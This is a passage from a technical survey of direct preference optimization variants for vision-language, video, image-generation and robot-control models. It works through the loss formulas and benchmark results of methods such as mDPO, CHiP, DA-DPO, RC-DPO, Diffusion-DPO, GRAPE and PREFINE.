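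The derivation of DPO does not fully support mDPO's image loss. Implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same input, but this loss compares them across two different images. The comparison should therefore include the term $\beta \log Z(m_w, q) - \beta \log Z(m_l, q)$, which mDPO omits. The loss is better understood as a way to make the answer depend on the image than as an estimate of preferences. A model can also lower the loss just by making the answer less likely for the damaged image, without describing the original any better.

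A third term, the *anchor*, pushes against this and against likelihood displacement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \delta \right)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the default, the anchor loss falls from 0.693 to 0.659 if the probability of "cup" doubles, and rises to 0.728 if it halves. The anchor pushes the preferred answer's reward up, even after the reward has passed zero. It does not guarantee a positive reward, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing one. mDPO adds the three losses with equal weight.

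On Object HalBench, 43.0 per cent of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object before preference training, compared with 44.3 per cent after DPO and 27.0 per cent after mDPO. Removing the anchor from mDPO raised the figure to 34.3 per cent, and removing the image pairs raised it to 40.3 per cent, so the image pairs contributed more. The clearest change was on questions with a false premise, such as one about an object that isn't in the photo. The average score on these questions was 1.50 out of 6 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO, though the category has only about a dozen questions.

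### Visual guidance

V-DPO builds the difference between seeing and not seeing the image into the training goal itself. Xie and colleagues borrow *classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of a condition on a model's output. Applied to an answer $y$ about an image $v$ and question $x$, it gives

$$\hat\pi(y \mid v, x) \propto \pi(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi(y \mid v, x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \right)^{\gamma}$$

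The ratio shows how much the image changes the probability of the answer, and a $\gamma$ above 1 increases that change. Suppose a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.2 and "knife" 0.4 without the photo, and gives both 0.3 with it. At $\gamma = 2$, the guided scores are $0.2 \times 1.5^2 = 0.45$ for "cup" and $0.4 \times 0.75^2 = 0.225$ for "knife". The two words were equally likely with the photo alone, but guidance makes "cup" twice as likely as "knife".

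Guidance normally takes effect while a model is writing, which requires a second calculation without the image for every token. V-DPO instead adds a visual guidance term to the objective from which it derives its loss, so the model learns during training to depend more on the image. Xie and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers and pairs of images, using image-generation software to alter photos automatically. They report significant improvements over the baselines on several hallucination benchmarks and found that V-DPO learned especially well from the image pairs, which supports the idea behind mDPO. However, the guidance only works if the image already has some effect on the model's predictions. If the probability of "cup" is the same with and without the image, the ratio is 1 and no value of $\gamma$ changes the score.

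### Several levels of text and image

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, combine these ideas. Their loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CHiP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{response}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{segment}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}$$

The image part is the same as in mDPO, and the response part is ordinary DPO on whole answers. The segment part gives more weight to the words that differ between the two answers, as in RLHF-V. The token part is based on the sum of KL divergences at every position in an answer:

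$$D(y) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, m, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, m, y_{<t}) \big)$$

The token loss is $\beta D(y_w) - \beta D(y_l)$, but training treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant, so the loss as printed only pushes the policy away from the reference policy along the rejected answer. The loss has no lower bound, although its small weight ($\gamma = 0.1$) limits its influence.

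Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 and Muffin on about 5,000 corrected answers from the RLHF-V project. The table shows their LLaVA results beside mDPO's, in per cent. AMBER is another test of image descriptions, and *coverage* is the share of an image's objects that the model mentions.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench, answers with an invented object | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, coverage |
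|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | None | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| | mDPO | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | None | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | None | 14.1 | 48.6 | 61.0 |
| | DPO | 11.0 | 38.9 | 61.0 |
| | CHiP | 4.9 | 24.5 | 57.8 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for comparing losses on the same model. (They don't show whether CHiP is better than mDPO, because the models and the training data differ.)

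A model can also reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Coverage, the share of objects a model mentions, fell by 8 points for Bunny with mDPO and by 3 points for LLaVA-1.6 with CHiP, so some of the improvement may come from shorter or more cautious descriptions. That can't explain all of it, because LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less after mDPO even though its coverage rose slightly.

CHiP works best when its image and text losses are combined. Adding only the image loss to DPO lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 11.0 to 9.8 per cent, and adding only the two finer text losses lowered it to 9.2. Adding all three lowered it to 4.9. When experts compared answers on MMHal-Bench, they preferred CHiP's in 24 per cent of cases and found no difference from DPO's in 63.5 per cent, a smaller advantage than one would expect from the automatic scores.

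Fu and colleagues also compared ways to damage the image. Adding a moderate amount of noise worked best, at 4.9 per cent, followed by cropping at 5.8. Rotating the image gave 7.8, blacking it out 9.4, and replacing it with a random photo 10.9, which was hardly better than DPO. Wang and colleagues had also found that random photos worked poorly. A random photo teaches the model little about detail because the model can reject it without checking small objects. For example, it can reject a beach photo for a kitchen caption without looking for a cup.

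### Easy pairs and lost abilities

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue that pairs of answers with obvious differences dominate training. They divided held-out pairs into four groups by estimated difficulty and tracked each group's implicit rewards while training LLaVA-1.5. Rewards rose quickly for the easy groups and stayed lower throughout for the hard ones.

DA-DPO estimates the difficulty of each pair with two existing models. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, gives one gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The difference between the answers' log-probabilities under an existing vision-language model gives another. Qiu and colleagues convert each gap to its approximate rank in the dataset, a number between 0 and 1, and take a weighted average. Adding 1 gives a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, which is close to 2 for the easiest pairs. The loss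 is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat\beta\, [\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)] \big)$$

Multiplying the margin has the same effect as raising $\beta$ for that pair. The easiest pair needs only half the margin of the hardest to reach the same loss, so its influence on training fades sooner. But easier pairs start with more influence. A pair's influence is proportional to $\hat\beta\, \sigma(-\hat\beta \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is its margin. At $\Delta = 0$, the easiest pair has twice the influence of the hardest, and it has less only once the margin passes 0.88.

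Qiu and colleagues trained three models on 180,000 automatically generated pairs. The table shows the percentage of AMBER answers that contain a hallucination (lower is better) and the percentage accuracy on GQA and SEED-Bench, two tests of general visual understanding.

| Model | Training | AMBER | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | None | 36.4 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| | DPO | 35.7 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
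| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | None | 33.9 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| | DPO | 45.7 | 60.9 | 53.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 32.2 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7B | None | 70.4 | 59.6 | 75.8 |
| | DPO | 59.0 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| | DA-DPO | 51.8 | 59.2 | 75.6 |

DPO lowered general ability in every case, and DA-DPO recovered much of the loss. The largest drop, from 62.0 to 45.3 on GQA, was in a model that another team had trained and released, so differences in training may explain part of it. With the other two models, DPO lowered GQA scores by 2 to 5 points. The scores fell by only about 1 to 2 points when Qiu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 pairs from other datasets. The main risk seems to be heavy training on a large set of artificial errors.

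Removing the easiest half of the pairs worked less well, with scores of 56.3 on GQA and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. When the researchers trained on each quarter of the data separately, the hardest pairs were not the most useful for reducing hallucinations. They think some of those pairs are mislabeled, with a correct answer marked as the bad one.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, find that results also depend largely on whether the pairs resemble what the reference policy would write. If an expert's correction uses wording that the model would produce once in a trillion answers, training that makes it a thousand times as likely still leaves it at one in a billion. Their method, OPA-DPO, has an expert correct the model's own answers and brings both versions into line with what the model would write. With 4,800 examples, it cut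 LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by a further 13.26 per cent on AMBER and 5.39 per cent on Object HalBench, compared with the previous best method, which used 16,000.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Describing a photo calls for accuracy, but a geometry problem with a diagram also calls for a chain of reasoning. Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 for the InternVL family of open models, trains such chains with three losses at once:

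$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = 0.8\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

DPO teaches the model which of two solutions is better. The quality term judges each solution separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{quality}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \delta \big) - \log \sigma\big( \delta - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l) \big)$$

Its first half has the same form as mDPO's anchor, except that $\delta$ is a running average of earlier rewards instead of a fixed number. The second half pushes the rejected solution's reward below the same threshold. The supervised term is usually added to guard against likelihood displacement, and it also keeps the reasoning coherent.

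For questions with a known answer, each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution from the model itself. For open questions, the model's full response is the preferred one. To make the rejected one, the developers cut that response in half and have the model finish it without the image. Like mDPO, this method targets neglect of the image, but it withholds the image only when generating the rejected response. Training compares both responses with the image present, so the partition function cancels.

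MPO raised the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 58.3 to 67.0 per cent, about level with a version of the model almost ten times as large. Newer models have since overtaken these 2024 scores, but the InternVL developers kept the method for later releases, including InternVL3 in 2025.

### Hallucination inside the chain of reasoning

In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two models that reason at length, both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucinated more on AMBER than the original model. They also gave less attention to the image and more to text. A long chain of reasoning adds many text tokens, including the model's own earlier claims, and these compete with the image for attention.

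Fang and colleagues also checked the chains and the final answers separately. The answer almost never contained invented objects when the chain had none, but it usually repeated the error when the chain had one. The researchers conclude that mistakes spread from the chain to the answer. The results are consistent with this, but a confusing photo could also cause both errors.

The C3PO method starts with supervised training on the model's own reasoning chains, minus the 10 per cent of tokens that carry the least information. For the preference training that follows, a stronger model corrects hallucinations in a chain to make the preferred version. The rejected versions are the original chain, one the model writes with parts of the image masked, and one it writes when prompted to rely on its general knowledge. The loss applies DPO to the chain alone and to the chain with its answer, and adds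 an anchor.

In a test on 300 photos, C3PO reduced the share of captions that mentioned an invented object by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points across five models. The smallest drop was for R1-Onevision, from 36.7 to 35.0 per cent, or about five captions. The gains were more consistent than those from OPA-DPO, which helped some models and made one worse.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, explain why ordinary DPO does so little for the chain. A response consists of a chain $c$ followed by an answer $a$, so its log-probability splits into two parts:

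$$\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

DPO can increase its margin through either the reasoning chain or the answer. When Kong and colleagues tracked both during OPA-DPO training, the margin grew faster on the answer. They then trained a version on pairs with the same chain but different answers, so the model could learn nothing about chains. Its hallucination rate was close to that of training on whole responses. Removing the images, which should also have mattered, made similarly little difference in the mDPO experiments.

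Their method, RC-DPO (reasoning-conditioned DPO), adds a loss that keeps the preferred answer and changes the chain before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RC}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_w \mid x, c_l)} \right)$$

Kong and colleagues find a good chain $c_w$ by running a tree search in which a verifier scores complete attempts for logic, correctness and agreement with the image. They make a bad chain by deleting the 20 per cent of tokens that attend most to the image from an ordinary one. In the kitchen example, a chain might lose the words "cup" and "beside the plate". They add this loss, weighted by 0.1, to the ordinary DPO loss on whole responses.

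The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object on Object HalBench.

| Model | No preference training | OPA-DPO | RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

These are large reductions, and removing the new loss increased hallucinations the most. Its advantage was smaller on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. On the hardest questions, R1-Onevision's accuracy rose from 76.5 per cent to 83.2 with OPA-DPO and 84.8 with RC-DPO.

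It is less clear why the loss works. Kong and colleagues say it aligns the reasoning chain, but the formula contains only the probability of the answer *given* a chain. The loss therefore teaches the model to rely on good chains, while only the ordinary DPO term teaches it to write them. The loss also penalises the model for reaching the right answer after a damaged chain, even though a model that read the image well could still answer correctly. And since the two answers follow different text, the partition functions don't cancel, just as they don't for mDPO's image pairs.

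The two 2026 papers share several researchers, but their results aren't directly comparable. Both used captions of 300 photos from the same collection, yet MM-Eureka's rate before preference training was 44.0 per cent in one and 34.0 per cent in the other. Their results also suggest different weaknesses. In C3PO, removing DPO on whole responses did more harm than removing DPO on the chains, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that whole-response training mostly teaches the answer.

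### Video

Judging an answer about a video may require checking it against minutes of footage. Zhang, Gui and colleagues avoided this in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (2024) by having a language model score answers using a detailed written caption instead of the video. It scored several answers to each question, which produced about 17,000 preference pairs. After DPO, the video model's accuracy on questions about videos was 8.1 per cent higher than after supervised fine-tuning. That result is from an early generation of video models, and any mistake or omission in a caption carries over into the labels.

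*Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding* (2025) builds preference pairs by having the model answer a question twice, once with the relevant part of the video and once without it. The answer given with the relevant part becomes the preferred one. This method is similar to the way MPO makes rejected answers for images, and it needs no human labels. It improved two video models on three long-video benchmarks. Its weakness is that a model sometimes guesses correctly without the relevant frames, so the pair contains two good answers.

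### What GRPO has taken over

Online reinforcement learning has become a standard way to teach vision-language models to reason. It suits tasks such as visual mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For example, MM-Eureka uses rule-based rewards, and *Searching Videos as Trees* applies GRPO to video.

DPO and its variants are still used both before and after online reinforcement learning. InternVL3.5, from August 2025, trains first with MPO on existing pairs and then online with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. The offline stage takes less compute and gives the online stage a better model to start from. C3PO and RC-DPO use preference pairs later, to correct models that have already learned to reason. A reward for the final answer doesn't penalise a chain that mentions a knife that isn't in the image but still reaches the right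 answer, so this kind of error can survive reinforcement learning. Preference pairs can target it directly if a person or an automated check can tell which chain is faithful to the image.

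## Image generators and robot controllers

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so we can compute the log-ratio in the DPO loss by adding up logarithms. For image generators and many robot controllers, calculating the probability of a particular image or movement is impractical, so DPO needs a substitute for the log-ratio.

### From likelihoods to denoising errors

Most image generators of the past few years are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise. In training, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, in proportions set by a step number $t$, and a network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of $T$ steps. Many sequences of noisy images can lead to the same final image, and computing that image's probability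 would require summing over all of them, which is infeasible.

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this sum. The derivation, set out in the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), begins by moving the reward from the image to the whole denoising path. Each step samples from a Gaussian with a known formula, so the probability of a path can be computed, much like that of an agent's attempt. The implicit reward of an image is then the average log-ratio over the paths that lead to it. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) points out that the KL penalty now also applies to paths, and that it is an upper bound on the original penalty for images.

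Processing every step of every path would still take too much computation, so training uses one random step at a time, which minimises an upper bound on the loss for whole paths. The bound holds because the log-ratio of a path is $T$ times the average log-ratio of its steps, and $-\log \sigma$ is convex, so the loss at an average is never more than the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality).

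The remaining difficulty is finding paths that end in the recorded image. Wallace and colleagues add noise to the image, as in ordinary training. This is an approximation, so the final loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

For bell curves of equal width, the log-ratio of a step reduces to a difference between squared errors. Let $d_\theta(x)$ be the amount by which the trained model's error on an image exceeds the reference model's, for a prompt $c$:

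$$d_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[ \log \sigma\big( -B\,[\, d_\theta(x^w) - d_\theta(x^l)\,] \big) \big]$$

The constant $B$ combines $\beta$, $T$ and a weight for the step. The loss falls when the model's improvement over the reference model at removing noise is greater for the preferred image $x^w$ than for the rejected image $x^l$.

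Tiny changes in error have large effects on the loss. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives $B = 2500$ as an example value. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on both images. If training changes the error to 0.0998 on the preferred image and 0.1001 on the rejected one, the margin is $2500 \times 0.0003 = 0.75$ and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.387.

Diffusion-DPO applies the same preference at every step, although early and late steps shape different aspects of the image. Like comparing an agent's whole attempts, this doesn't identify which step made the image worse. The survey describes several later methods that use different preferences for different steps.

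### When both images get worse

If the errors in the example rose to 0.1020 and 0.1025 instead, the loss would be 0.252, which is lower than in the good outcome even though the model has become worse at denoising both images. This is another form of likelihood displacement, which *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports in the training of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both errors tended to rise as the margin grew, and after long training the images developed oversaturated colours and odd textures.

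Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected image whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output. If $g^w \cdot g^l$ is positive, raising the rejected image's error also tends to raise the preferred image's. The method then multiplies the rejected image's gradient by

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g^w\|^2}{g^w \cdot g^l}$$

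and caps this factor at 1. Suppose $\|g^w\|^2 = 1$ and $g^w \cdot g^l = 2$. At full strength, a small step would change the preferred image's error in proportion to $-1 + 2 = +1$. With a safety margin of $\mu = 0.6$, the factor is 0.2 and the change is $-1 + 0.4 = -0.6$, so the error falls. Strictly, the guarantee requires gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which take about 72 per cent more training time. The output gradients are a cheap stand-in, and $\mu$ leaves room for the mismatch.

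Fu and colleagues trained two models on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between generated images. They evaluated the results with five automatic scorers and no human judges. The table shows the average scores from one of these scorers, ImageReward.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
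| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |

Diffusion-DPO's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 67 per cent of comparisons, averaged over the five scorers, and the safeguard raised this to 77 per cent. But supervised fine-tuning did better than plain Diffusion-DPO on all five scorers and about as well as the safeguarded version. With the stronger SDXL, supervised fine-tuning lowered all five scores. As with UltraFeedback, the preferred outputs were probably worse than the stronger model's own.

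Li and colleagues extend the loss to *flow matching*, which many newer image generators use instead of diffusion. A flow-matching model learns the velocity that carries a sample from noise to a clean image along a nearly straight path. The path contains no randomness, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues add noise at each step without changing the distribution of images at any stage. Each step then follows a bell curve again, and the same derivation gives the same loss, with errors in velocity replacing errors in noise.

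They also argue that DPO stops learning too early for images, because its weight on a pair vanishes once the two errors are far enough apart, while fine visual detail needs many small updates. Their version uses a weight that changes linearly with the margin and never falls below a small positive value, and its reference model slowly follows the trained one. They report better results than earlier variants on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the flow-matching model SD3-Medium. However, the changes weaken two of DPO's restraints, the fading weight and the fixed reference model.

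### Movements as outputs

A robot's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the position to which its gripper should move. The ordinary log-ratio can still be used if the policy outputs a single bell curve over movements, because the curve's density is easy to compute. Contrastive preference learning can use that density directly. But a single bell curve describes many tasks poorly. If people sometimes reach round an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the curve's average runs into the obstacle.

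Developers mostly build robot controllers in one of two ways. Some controllers divide each movement into a limited set of values and output them as tokens, which keeps the probabilities readable but makes the movement less precise. Others generate movements by diffusion or flow matching. *ACG* (2025) describes the flow-matching version, in which the policy starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an *action chunk*, a short run of consecutive movements. These controllers can represent several good ways to do a task, but like image generators, they don't directly provide the likelihood of their outputs.

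### Choosing among proposed movements

*DeformPAM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024) used Diffusion-DPO to train a scorer for a real two-armed robot. The robot had to sweep a pile of nuts into a T shape, arrange a looped rope into a circle, and unfold a crumpled T-shirt. Its policy is a diffusion model that takes a 3D scan of the object and chooses the details of a fixed type of action, such as where to pick up the rope and where to put it down.

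Chen and colleagues first trained this policy on human demonstrations covering 200 to 400 object states per task. They then ran the robot and recorded eight proposed actions in each state it reached. An annotator added a better action, ranked the reasonable proposals and left the poor ones unranked. If five of the eight proposals are ranked, one state gives 33 pairs: 10 among the ranked proposals, 15 between ranked and unranked proposals, and 8 between the annotator's action and the proposals. The two actions in each pair start from the same state, and the annotator judges the actions themselves, so a lucky outcome can't affect the label.

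After DPO training on 100 to 200 such states per task, the robot still samples eight proposals from the *supervised* policy, scores each with the implicit reward and carries out the best. The score is the negative of $d_\theta$, averaged over random noise and scaled, with the supervised policy as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues had suggested using the supervised policy for proposals and the implicit reward for scoring after their beam search experiments.

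Over 20 trials per task, this method improved the final result on all three tasks compared with the supervised policy alone. Proposals from the DPO-trained policy were worse, and on the T-shirt task the robot did worse with them than with the supervised policy, even though the same scorer chose among them. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on so few pairs made the policy forget some of what it had learned. Adding the annotators' best actions to the supervised data helped only slightly on the two shaping tasks. The good action was often among the eight proposals, but the policy rarely gave it a high probability.

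An explicit reward model trained on the same rankings did worse than the implicit one on the nuts and rope tasks, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found for chat. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on small datasets, and say the explicit model did well on the T-shirt task because it was simpler and had more data. The T-shirt data came from more attempts (about 50, against 25 for the nuts) but covered fewer states (146 against 200), so the amount of data is at best part of the explanation.

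### Whole attempts by a vision-language-action model

A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied trajectory-level DPO to OpenVLA, an open model of this kind with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, so DPO's ordinary log-ratio works. Ranking the robot's attempts more finely than by success or failure was harder.

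GRAPE has a vision-language model divide each task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it over a plate and putting it down. Another model marks key points in the image, and GPT-4o writes a cost function for each stage. The score of an attempt $\zeta$ is

$$R(\zeta) = 0.01 \log \pi(\zeta) + 0.01 \prod_i e^{-C_i} + 2\, I(\zeta)$$

where $\pi(\zeta)$ is the probability that the policy gives the attempt, $C_i$ is the cost of stage $i$, and $I$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhang and colleagues multiply the stage terms instead of adding the costs because failures in early stages affect later ones. But the product equals $e^{-\sum_i C_i}$, so it ranks attempts exactly as the plain sum of costs would. And unless costs are negative, the whole term adds at most 0.01, which could matter only when two attempts are almost tied. Yet removing it lowered average success in simulation from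 43.1 to 36.8 per cent, which is hard to explain with these weights.

The real-robot tests used a Franka arm. After supervised training on 320 demonstrations of picking and placing, pressing buttons and knocking things over, the robot tried 15 tasks five times each. Pairing the best and worst attempts at each task gave only 15 preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues then tested each model ten times on each of 30 tasks, some familiar and others with changes to the background, objects, actions or wording.

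| Model | Familiar tasks (%) | All 30 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Octo, supervised | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| OpenVLA, supervised | 45.0 | 32.3 |
| OpenVLA, step-level DPO | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| OpenVLA, GRAPE | 67.5 | 50.3 |

Overall, GRAPE succeeded in 54 more trials out of 300 than supervised training, a large gain for so few pairs. On familiar tasks, it succeeded in nine more out of 40. The paper's headline improvements of 51.79 per cent on familiar tasks and 58.20 per cent on unseen ones are relative increases. In simulation, selecting pairs by score worked better than choosing them at random from successes and failures, which gave a success rate of 34.6 per cent. Repeating the process added little, raising the success rate from 43.1 per cent after one round to 44.9 per cent after three.

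The cost functions can also express other goals. Giving more weight to collisions cut the real robot's collision rate from 53.3 to 29.8 per cent, and its success rate still rose from 34.6 to 54.3 per cent. A version trained for speed took 12 per cent fewer steps but collided slightly more often than the supervised model.

### Preferences for flow-matching robots

According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robotics is now the largest application of flow-matching policies because they generate movements faster than diffusion does. The best-known example is π0, a vision-language-action model. GRAPE's loss can't be applied to π0 unchanged, and PPO has the same problem because it needs the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces that ratio with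 the change in the flow-matching error on each sample, much as Diffusion-DPO does for images.

Several methods apply preferences to such controllers. *FlowPRO* (2026) fine-tunes flow-matching vision-language-action models with a preference loss and no reward model. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses human interventions to guide the policy while it runs, without training it further. *PrefPI* (2026) uses preferences to steer a robot towards behaviour outside its original data. In one test, a policy that at first barely threw an object threw it much farther by the fourteenth round.

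### Comparing sequences of subgoals

Long tasks can also be divided between two policies. A high-level policy sets a subgoal every few steps, such as a position for the gripper, and a low-level policy chooses the movements to reach it. Training both together is unstable, because a subgoal that fails early in training may work once the low-level policy has improved. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train the low-level policy by reinforcement learning and the high-level one with DPO on pairs of subgoal sequences.

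They treat this as a *bilevel* problem, in which the high-level policy maximises its own reward on the condition that the low-level policy is the best possible one for the subgoals it receives. Their method, DIPPER, turns the condition into a penalty, which gives each subgoal $g$ the implicit reward

$$\hat r(s, g) = \beta \log \pi^H(g \mid s, g^*) - \lambda \big( V^L(s,g) - V^L_*(s,g) \big)$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the high-level policy, $g^*$ is the final goal, $V^L$ is the expected reward of the current low-level policy when pursuing the subgoal, and $V^L_*$ is the same quantity for the best low-level policy. There is no reference policy because suitable pretrained ones are rare in robotics.

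The difference $V^L - V^L_*$ is never positive. If it is −0.4 for the preferred sequence and 0 for the rejected one, then at $\lambda = 1$ the preferred sequence starts with a margin of 0.4, and the weight on the pair falls from 0.50 to 0.40. DIPPER therefore learns less from a good sequence that the low-level policy can't yet follow well. But a subgoal that no policy could reach gets no penalty, since both values are then equally low.

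DIPPER gets its preference labels from the environment rather than from people, marking as preferred the sequence that spends more of its recorded steps at the final goal. Singh and colleagues say these labels don't depend on the low-level policy. The labels stay fixed once recorded, but the states the robot reached depended on how capable that policy was at the time, so an old label can favour the wrong sequence.

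All tests were in simulation, with five training runs each. DIPPER outperformed the other methods by up to 40 per cent at picking and placing, pushing, and a kitchen task such as opening a microwave and then turning a gas knob. Three earlier hierarchical methods beat it in an easier maze. DIPPER also outperformed single-level DPO and a version of itself without the penalty. Its success rates at pushing and at picking and placing were still well below 50 per cent, even though every method had one human demonstration to help train the low-level policy on the harder tasks.

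### Making an existing controller safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller that performs well but breaks safety limits, for example by running too fast. It uses recordings of 100 safe attempts and 20 unsafe ones. DPO needs two actions from the same state, but two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state, so PREFINE samples a second action from the current policy at each recorded state. The recorded action is preferred if the attempt was safe, and the sampled action is preferred if it was unsafe. A supervised term on the safe actions keeps the controller good at its task.

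Verma and colleagues call the resulting sequence a *counterfactual trajectory*, but the policy could not produce it, because it keeps the recorded states even though a different action would have led to different ones. In effect, the method compares single actions and assumes that the policy's choice is worse than a safe recording and better than an unsafe one. This assumption is often false. By their own count, about 70 per cent of comparisons for one simulated runner had contradictory safety labels early in training, and 62 per cent did later. Taking the second action from the most similar recorded state, where one was available, raised these figures to 90 and 75 per cent.

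The tests covered 12 simulated control tasks. The table averages the paper's results for each task. A cost below 1 counts as safe.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Cloning safe attempts | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preference learning without the supervised term | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
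| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE has the best balance of reward and cost. On one task, training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than 10 for SafeDICE and CPQ, two earlier methods for learning safe behaviour from recordings. PREFINE kept all of the reward for a simulated ant, but its average reward is about a quarter below the original controller's, and on a task with a rolling ball the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41, so the claim that it keeps expert-level performance is too strong. The supervised term is essential, because without it the reward dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

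## Household planning from camera images

The text version of ALFWorld names the objects in front of the agent. A planner that works from camera images has to recognise them itself, in a view that shows only part of a room. EMMA, a visual agent from 2023, learned to plan from images with help from a language model in a parallel text world. ALFWorld provides each scene as both images and text, with the same objects and rules, so what the language model works out from the text can guide the agent in the matching visual scene. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *MCTS-EP* that EMMA had a success rate of 82 per cent on the visual tasks and averaged 19.5 steps per attempt. They add that it needed several attempts at a task to reach that rate, which would be impractical in a real home.

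A real home also has no matching text version. Later methods build preference pairs from the visual agent's own attempts and differ mainly in who or what decides which item in each pair is better.

### One view and one action at a time

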